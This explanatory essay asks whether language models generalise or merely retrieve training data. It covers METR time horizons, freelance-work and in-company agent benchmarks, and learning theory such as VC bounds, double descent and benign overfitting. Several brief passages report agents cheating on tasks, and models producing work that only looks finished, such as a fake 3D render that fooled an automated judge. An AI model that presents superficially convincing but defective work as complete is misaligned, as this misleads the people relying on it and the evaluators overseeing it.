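# Why AI systems are not yet plainly superhuman, and whether they learn or only absorb their training data

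## The question, the positions and the terms

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The largest models hold more factual knowledge than any person, write software and do well in professional exams, but they still fail at work that ordinary people do reliably. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the models mainly store and recombine what people have written. Others think the models learn general methods, but disagree about how well that learning works.

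In *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made a single discovery. Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and would see a cure. Amodei had no full answer, but he granted that models were already better than people at retaining facts and guessed that a discovery also takes a level of skill that models had not quite reached. In February 2025 Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* repeated the puzzle and reported that Patel had still received no good answers.

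The premise that AI systems are not yet plainly superhuman no longer holds, because in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, as John Pavlus recounts in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. The disagreement continued even after a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* quotes Musk declaring that superintelligence was here, and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, objected in a post that NDTV (2026) reprinted.

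### How developers make and use a language model

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed set of rules for computing an output from an input and those numbers. The parameters start out random. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, gives them useful values.

In pretraining, the model receives a sequence of tokens (units of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. If the model gave that token a probability p, the penalty, called the loss, is −log p. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a certain and correct prediction, about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Training lowers the average loss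 over trillions of tokens.

This objective rewards a correct prediction however the model arrives at it. Amodei expects models to do more than store text because some continuations are hard to predict from storage alone. For example, a model has to supply "four" to finish "two plus two equals". If Mary puts an object in a room and Chuck removes it while she is away, a model has to keep track of what Mary does not know to continue the story. A sceptic can reply that the training text contains many such sums and stories, and that storing enough of them would also lower the loss.

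A model's average loss falls very predictably as developers add data and computing power. Particular abilities are much harder to forecast, and Amodei told Patel that arithmetic, for example, sometimes arrives abruptly. An ability that appears suddenly on a test may have been developing for some time, because the probability a model assigns to the correct sum may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model outputs it.

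Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described a simple version of this to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model gets a problem and takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that score becomes the training signal for every step. The model learns nothing until it proposes a solution. This kind of training produces reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, which write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

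A model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use, but the content of its context window changes. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including the user's request, any accompanying documents and the model's own output so far. A model can pick up a new task from instructions or examples in that window, which researchers call in-context learning. None of this remains in the parameters when the window closes. A developer can save notes and paste them into a later window, but the model has to read them afresh. Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience while a system is in use, would require more than in-context learning and saved notes.

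Pretraining and in-context learning have no obvious counterparts in human life. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei suggested to Patel that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. Sutskever doubts that pretraining has a human counterpart.

### Recalling, blending and calculating

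The product 37 × 48 is 1,776, and a model could arrive at it in at least three ways.

A model's training data may have included the line "37 × 48 = 1776", and the model may have stored it. Memorisation is the information that a model holds about particular training examples beyond what the general pattern would let it predict. Retrieval is answering by recalling a stored answer or a near match to it. Memorisation can occur without retrieval, since a model may hold the line in its parameters and still calculate the product.

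Or the model may blend neighbouring cases, which is called interpolation. Suppose the training text contained 36 × 48 = 1,728 and 38 × 48 = 1,824 but not 37 × 48. The model could take the halfway point between the two products, 1,776, which is the correct answer.

Or the model may follow a procedure: 37 × 8 is 296, 37 × 40 is 1,480, and the two add up to 1,776.

The answer alone doesn't show which of these happened, but less familiar numbers make it possible to tell. Probably no one had written down the product 3,704 × 4,815 for a model to read, yet the procedure still gives the exact answer, 17,834,760. Using a near match such as 3,700 × 4,800 gives 17,760,000, which is close but wrong. Averaging the four surrounding round products (3,700 or 3,800 times 4,800 or 4,900) gives 18,187,500, about 2% too high.

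If the model weights those four neighbours in proportion to their closeness, the blended answer is exactly right. But working out the weights takes multiplication, so a model that did this would have a general method. Blending and calculating are therefore less distinct than the words suggest.

Interpolation also has a strict geometric sense, in which a new case lies inside the region that the training cases enclose. This definition leaves open how the model reaches its answer. If the training data include products all around 37 × 48, then computing 37 × 48 is interpolation in the geometric sense, even if the model uses the multiplication procedure taught in school.

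Generalisation is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. The term also describes a result, whatever method produced it, so the model that averages 1,728 and 1,824 to get 37 × 48 has generalised. A claim that a model "generalises" therefore means little unless we know how much the new cases differ from the training data. A missing pair of two-digit numbers is a small step, longer numbers are a bigger one, and multiplication in base eight is bigger still. The claim also fails if there was contamination, meaning that the test questions or their answers were in the training data.

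A wrong answer also does not show that a model lacks the procedure. People make slips when they multiply four-digit numbers in their heads, and a model may likewise have a sound method that it carries out unreliably. The kind of error is still informative, because a dropped carry suggests a procedure that went wrong, while an answer of the right size with arbitrary final digits suggests blending.

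Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, described this problem in Communications of the ACM in 2023. His group had asked successive models for plans in Blocks World, a toy domain in which a planner restacks blocks. GPT-4 got 30% of the plans right, more than its predecessors, but he could not tell from the score whether it was now searching for plans or had only become better at approximate retrieval.

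### What "superhuman" can mean

People use "superhuman" for several achievements. The most modest is doing one task better than the best person. Chess programs did this in the 1990s by brute-force search, but people learned little from it about what computers could do elsewhere. Models enter the human range at different times for different tasks. Amodei said in 2023 that this unevenness had surprised him, because he had once pictured intelligence as a single scale on which the dullest person and Einstein sit close together.

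A more demanding standard is to do most tasks better than the professionals who do them for a living. Showing that an AI meets this standard would take a broad sample of real work, not a single feat. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes a post in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, predicts something at least this strong, that AI will vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field.

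The third standard is whether the system is better than people at learning whatever it encounters. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces a passage in which Sutskever argues that a human being is not an artificial general intelligence (a system with human-level ability across the board), because a human lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He gives the example of a superintelligent fifteen-year-old, who would know very little but be a great student.

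A model could have either of these last two abilities without the other. It could outdo professionals at most tasks because its developers had trained it on each one at great expense, and still be a poor learner. A superb learner would fail most professional examinations if it had not yet studied the material.

Musk's announcement followed one extraordinary result, and LeCun answered with examples of things that people learn quickly, such as driving a car. Both could be right about the facts, and NDTV notes that researchers have no agreed threshold for superintelligence that would settle the dispute. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies reasoning in people and machines, goes further in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it.

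### Three positions

Kambhampati is the most persistent defender of the view that models mainly retrieve and recombine. He told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval" across its training text, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the chain of thought fills the context window with words that make a suitable continuation more likely, much as people mumble to jog their memory, and does not record any reasoning. He thinks progress has been quickest in mathematics and programming because a checker can tell right from wrong there, so developers can reward sequences of steps that lead to correct answers. The model then absorbs enough of these sequences, on his account, to piece together a plausible result without learning the general procedure. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati,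 Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) describe what they see as the sources of these models' power and the misconceptions about them.

Part of Kambhampati's evidence is a 2025 experiment in which his laboratory replaced a model's correct intermediate steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones and found that it performed no worse on a formal reasoning task. This is a good reason not to read the steps as a report of how the model got its answer. It is weaker evidence for retrieval, because a model could actually calculate the answer internally while printing nonsense. Kambhampati does not dispute the achievements, and when Pavlus asked him about the unit distance result, he spoke of "wondrous times".

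People often group this view with the "stochastic parrots" argument. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and co-authors claimed that a language model strings together forms of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. Someone could accept this argument and still reject Kambhampati's argument about retrieval, because a system can follow a general procedure without attaching meaning to its inputs, as a pocket calculator does with numbers.

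The second position is that models learn general methods and that training and deployment will close the remaining gaps. Wang, as quoted by Raj, says that models no longer lack intelligence but still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that GPT-1 trained on a narrow body of literary text (fan fiction, he thinks) and did not generalise well. Generalisation began to appear with GPT-2, which trained on a broad sample of the web. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model could continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, though it had never seen that exact list. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as developers move from mathematics contests to a wide range of tasks. He says they want enough breadth to produce generalisation and do not need to cover every skill. Wang and Amodei both lead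 the building of such models, so they know the subject closely but also have an interest in the answer.

Sutskever holds a third position, that models do learn but far less efficiently and durably than people. In his view they "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he compares two students for Patel to illustrate this. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so. He also suspects that companies design reinforcement-learning tasks with the published tests in mind. That would explain how a model can score very well on tests but, when a user asks it to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first. LeCun raised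 a similar objection after the Riemann proof, comparing billions of hours of driving data with a teenager's 20 hours of practice.

Amodei and Sutskever disagree less than this suggests. Amodei concedes that models need far more data than people do and calls the difference a puzzle, but he guesses that it probably does not matter, because a trained model adapts well within its context window. Patel asked him why, if models can learn that way, companies spend so much on teaching them to use particular office programs. Amodei again replied that training on a variety of tasks produces general skill. So the two men differ mainly over how far practice on many tasks carries over to tasks outside the training, which experiments can address.

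Some of these views have changed. In 2023 Kambhampati framed the choice as either faking reasoning from memory or actually reasoning, and his "somewhere in the middle" of 2026 is softer. Amodei says he still holds the hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that raw computing power and broad data matter much more than clever methods. Sutskever has shifted the most. Amodei remembers that when they met, just before OpenAI started, one of the first things Sutskever told him was that the models "just want to learn". By November 2025 Sutskever was telling Patel that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, and *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that he had made similar comments before. He still has faith in neural networks, but thinks researchers have yet to find the training method that would make them learn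 as people do.

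## Where current systems surpass people and where they fall short

Current models hold more factual knowledge than any person, and they also work fast. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than skilled professionals on the software tasks the agents complete. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can work through many steps towards a goal. Agents save time largely by taking fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

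Models are better than most people, and sometimes better than everyone, at mathematics and programming tasks whose results a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model also got full marks on a test of building working attacks on software, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis first appeared as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean-checked proof that they say settles a 1979 conjecture about the complexity of algebraic computations, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science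 research into days* (2026). VentureBeat adds that people still set the agenda for such work and supply the initial strategies.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls models' profile of abilities "jagged" because they reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at some tasks that most people find simple.

### How METR measures a time horizon

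METR's best-known measure is a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work unattended for two hours.

METR starts with more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can, and it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cases in which the agent cheated. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

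p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the regression uses the logarithm of the human time, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve equals 0.8.

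*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours by February 2026, and in May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a longer and more varied set of tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra now completes tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

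The long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a task set in which 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. METR also needs tasks that a model fails in order to find its limit, and it was running out of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

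Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will automate knowledge work. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. These criticisms weaken the absolute values more than the trend. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be too long by a factor of two, but the doubling time would stay the same. The unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem, because models may be improving faster on tidy, automatically scored problems than on anything else.

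### The distance between 50% and 80%

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls a 50% success rate a low bar and says that it does not address reliability, which he considers the key problem with generative AI. Horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours.

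Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a half-life model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. Opus 4.5 had an h of 289 minutes, so the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The measured horizon was 27 minutes, less than a third of that. For 27-minute tasks, the half-life model predicts 94% success, but METR's curve gives 80%, so Opus 4.5 failed more short tasks than its success on long ones would suggest.

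A mixture of tasks would produce this pattern. If the model cannot do 16% of the tasks at every length, and its chance of success on the others halves with every 6.4 hours of task length, then its overall success rate is 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, as measured. These two figures, both from a single fitted curve, are not enough to establish that the share is 16%. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so the exact size of the discrepancy is not very reliable.

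METR's results for GPT-5 support the same explanation and depend less on the fit. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, each attempt at these tasks would be close to a coin toss, and all six attempts at a task would have the same result only about 3% of the time. GPT-5 had uniform results on about two-thirds of the tasks, so its success clearly depended a great deal on what the task involved.

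For Mythos Preview, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours, which is closer to Naam's figure of 4 hours. However, the 50% horizon of 16 hours behind that prediction is only a lower limit, so the true gap may be larger.

Many jobs need reliability far above 80%. In the half-life model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The GPT-5 results suggest that a model fails some kinds of task every time. If so, it may not reach 99% on a mixed workload at any task length. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it launched in November 2026, gives some idea of current reliability in office work. The model answered 62.5% of test questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts,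 according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients have paid for. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of professional work and $200. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

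At launch, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, in the summer of 2026, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and were rising fast, so the best current agents may well do better.

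The testers gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. Even so, the results often looked better than they were. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and Fable 5's version looked convincing until evaluators examined the crude prongs that held the stone. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no textures.

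Agents' success rate on these projects did not fall as the human working time rose, and if anything it rose slightly. Agents could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished some pieces of digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore declined to calculate a time horizon from these results. This fits the reliability arithmetic above and extends it, since task length no longer predicts failure when the work is varied enough.

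AI systems can improve broadly and still be uneven. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. Models were improving continuously across the range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of them. However, the study covered only tasks that a language model could address in text, which leaves out many of the tasks that proved hardest in the Remote Labor Index.

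Both studies also use tasks that someone has already defined. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score on the Remote Labor Index would not mean AI could take over a whole profession, because the projects are too self-contained.

### Work inside AI companies

AI companies use their own agents more intensively than almost anyone, and OpenAI has published how its agents perform on its researchers' actual requests. In a November 2026 update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. An earlier post, *Research acceleration* (2026), reported in September that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour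 tasks.

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. They succeeded 72% of the time at answering technical questions and 29% at building environments for training and testing models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same data. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so the trend may not reflect changes in the models alone.

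Naam uses such company data to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated current systems. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than the horizons he extrapolates from METR's chart. Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors who are new to a project, and someone who knows the field well may be as much as ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would reduce the gap to three or four times. The rest could come from messier tasks or from the extrapolation itself.

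METR's November update included tasks with no answer key. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI researchers say the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, although one pretraining specialist credited an agent with important ideas.

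In another experiment, METR compared what people and agents achieve for the same money. It used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that they spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models started from an already highly tuned version and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. METR's estimates of the budget above which people are better value than agents ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, partly because contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

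### Explanations that do not involve memorisation

Models could fall short in all these ways even if they had learned excellent general methods. The simplest reason is that errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, so it can't reliably finish long tasks unless it notices and repairs its mistakes.

OpenAI's figures suggest that accumulating errors contribute to failure but are not its main cause. If we take three and six hours as typical lengths for its two groups of tasks, a constant hourly failure rate would reduce success from 46% at three hours to 21% at six. The agents succeeded on 35% of the longer tasks, a smaller drop than accumulating errors alone would cause.

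Agents also lack local context. METR compares them to a new hire or freelance contractor, who missed earlier conversations and lacks unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code. This would make AI least useful to people who know their projects best. In a METR trial that randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, experienced developers were 19% slower when they used early-2025 models, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. Those models are now far out of date, so the trial is better evidence that impressive tools can fail to save time than of how current tools perform.

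Human review can cancel much of the gain from faster work. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. People still have to check the code and decide what to ship. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work an agent at OpenAI presents as finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

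A similar gap appeared at Anthropic, where users of its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff may overestimate their own gains, but progress also depends on resources that working faster doesn't provide, such as computing power for experiments. Low output from a company or an industry is therefore weak evidence about what its models can do.

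Using another model to review the work is not yet a good solution. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. But it scored newer models far too high, putting GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9% when human reviewers put it at 6.25%. To catch a fake render, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, and agents are still poor at using 3D software.

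Poor tools also hold back AI agents. GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks on a test of ordinary computer use and took about 40 minutes per task. The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games when the software let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% when it did not.

### Wang's argument about intelligence

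Wang thinks models lack know-how and context rather than intelligence, which implies that only obstacles of this kind remain. In a November 2026 post quoted in Hindustan Times, he argues that models surpassed the raw cognitive demands of everyday engineering and business in late 2024, when they did extremely well on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. He thinks the Riemann proof shows that they have now exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field. Where models were still not useful, he says, "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck".

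Some of the data support him. Agents often fail tasks in the Remote Labor Index because they use professional software badly, and the best score rose sixfold in less than eight months as developers improved both the models and the tools around them. Missing context could also explain much of the difference between the time horizons METR measures and results inside companies.

But his argument assumes that tasks lie on a single scale of difficulty, so a system that can do the hardest task can do all the easier ones. How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for models. For example, the agents that programmed well could not transcribe music. The Riemann proof also came from work in which a computer could check every step, and a mathematician worked with the model for about six weeks.

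METR's judgement tasks are the most direct evidence against him. Models produced useless evaluation designs and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Missing context could explain the poor designs, since METR's researchers may have applied standards they had never written down. It is a weaker explanation for the poor scoring, because a model can read the whole argument, needs no special software and has presumably trained on a great deal of philosophy.

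Even where Wang is right that AI systems lack context, he doesn't explain why they continue to lack it. An able new employee also starts without local knowledge, but learns it within weeks and retains it. By October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent time a day. That gives the agents plenty of exposure to the company's work, but their parameters normally stay fixed while they work. If learning on the job counts as part of intelligence, as Sutskever thinks it should, then the agents' lack of context is partly a lack of intelligence.

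## What learning theory says about memorising and generalising

People who say that models only absorb their training data usually assume that a learner either stores examples or picks up something general. Classical statistics gave them good reason to think so. A wiggly curve can pass through ten scattered measurements exactly, but it will usually predict an eleventh badly because it fits the measurement errors as well as the trend. Statisticians call this overfitting.

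### The capacity bound

Learning theory makes the expectation precise for classifiers, which assign a label to each input. A learning program receives n labelled examples and picks a classifier from a set of candidates, such as all the functions a particular neural network could compute with different parameters. The training error is the share of the n examples that the chosen classifier gets wrong. The true error is the probability that the chosen classifier gets a new example wrong, assuming new examples come from the same source as the old ones.

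How far these two errors can differ depends on the capacity of the set of candidates. Capacity is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the candidates can fit under every possible labelling. It is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can fit all eight ways of giving two labels to three suitably placed points, but cannot fit all sixteen ways for any set of four points.

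For a set with VC dimension d, the following holds for every candidate at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

C is a fixed constant. If d is much smaller than n, a low training error is good evidence of a low true error. If the candidates can fit any labelling of the n training examples, d is at least n, and the last term is too large to rule out any value of the true error.

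The bound is a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that a learner can do well without such a guarantee. Textbooks nevertheless taught that a model with no training error would typically generalise poorly.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained ordinary image networks on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used the true labels in some runs and random labels in others, so that a frog might be labelled a truck, and kept the same settings for both. One network, with about 1.6 million parameters, fitted 100% of the training labels in both cases. On new images it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training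 on the random ones, which is about what guessing would achieve. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

Both CIFAR10 runs used the same network and training procedure, so nothing that depends on these alone can explain why one run generalised and the other did not. This rules out the VC dimension, which depends only on the set of candidates. Techniques that discourage complicated solutions don't explain the difference either, since switching two of them on raised the network's test accuracy only modestly, to 89.05%.

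Zhang and colleagues also tried randomising only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every label, and accuracy on new images fell gradually as the share of random labels rose. A network could therefore memorise many wrong labels and still learn the pattern in the correct ones.

### A rule that stores everything

The nearest-neighbour rule is a simpler example of a method that both memorises and generalises. It stores every training example and gives a new case the label of the most similar one. It makes no training errors, whatever the labels, because each stored example is its own nearest neighbour (unless identical inputs carry different labels). The capacity bound therefore gives no guarantee about its errors on new cases. Yet Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, as the number of stored examples grows without limit, the rule's error rate approaches at most twice that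 of the best possible rule.

Suppose that 90% of mushrooms with a certain appearance are edible. The best possible rule calls them all edible and is wrong 10% of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new mushroom the label of the stored example most like it. With enough stored examples, that neighbour looks almost exactly like the new mushroom, so the neighbour also has a 90% chance of being edible. The nearest-neighbour rule is wrong when one of the two is edible and the other is not, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. In general, where the best rule errs with probability r, the nearest-neighbour rule errs with probability 2r(1 − r), which is at most 2r.

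So pure retrieval can generalise, and a model that answers new questions correctly may still be retrieving. But it can need a very large number of stored examples. If each feature of an input has ten distinguishable values, covering every combination takes 100 examples for two features and 10²⁰ for 20. The rule also needs similar inputs to have the same answer, which is why looking up the nearest stored product fails for 3,704 × 4,815.

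### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that making a network larger often improves its predictions on new data, even when it can already memorise all its training examples. They trained a simple kind of network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of parameters. At first the error on new digits followed the textbook pattern, falling as the network became able to capture the real differences between digits, then rising as it began to fit accidents of the sample. The error peaked at 10,000 parameters, where the network could only just fit every training example and was useless for classifying new digits. With more parameters the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They named this curve double descent.

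The peak occurs because a network with barely enough parameters has essentially one way to fit the data exactly. It has to use every parameter, including those for features that hardly appear in the data, and its predictions swing wildly between the training points. A network with many more parameters can fit the data in many ways. Training then produces the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared parameters, and this solution tends to be smooth. Adding parameters allows more solutions, so the smallest norm keeps shrinking. When Belkin and colleagues fitted a curve to ten points, going from 40 features to 4,000 cut the norm (suitably scaled) from about 695 to about 159.

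The peak doesn't always appear. In most of the experiments in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), error kept falling as networks grew, but double descent showed up when the experimenters added wrong labels to the training set.

Most large language models are probably not past the double descent peak. They typically train on many more tokens than they have parameters, and their average loss stays well above zero. Belkin and colleagues similarly noted that fitting ImageNet exactly would take roughly a billion parameters, more than many image networks had at the time. Double descent therefore answers an objection to large models but does not explain how language models generalise.

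### How a perfect fit can be harmless

Benign overfitting means fitting errors in the data exactly without losing accuracy on new cases. Suppose a shop sells a loaf for £2, and 100 receipts record the price with random errors of a few pence, which average out. A model predicts the price on each receipt by adding a shared number to a number tied to that receipt's serial number. Many combinations of these numbers would fit the receipts exactly. The combination with the smallest sum of squares sets the shared number to the total of the recorded prices divided by 101, or about £1.98, and the numbers tied to the serial numbers make up the remaining differences. The model now reproduces every error on the 100 receipts. But a new receipt has a new serial number with nothing tied to it, so the model predicts £1.98.

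This works only if serial numbers far outnumber receipts, since a new receipt with the same number as an old one would inherit the old one's error. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) proved a general version for models that predict with a weighted sum of input features. Such a model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict with nearly the best possible accuracy only if the inputs vary slightly in many directions that hardly matter for prediction. These directions must greatly outnumber the examples, so that the noise can spread thinly across them.

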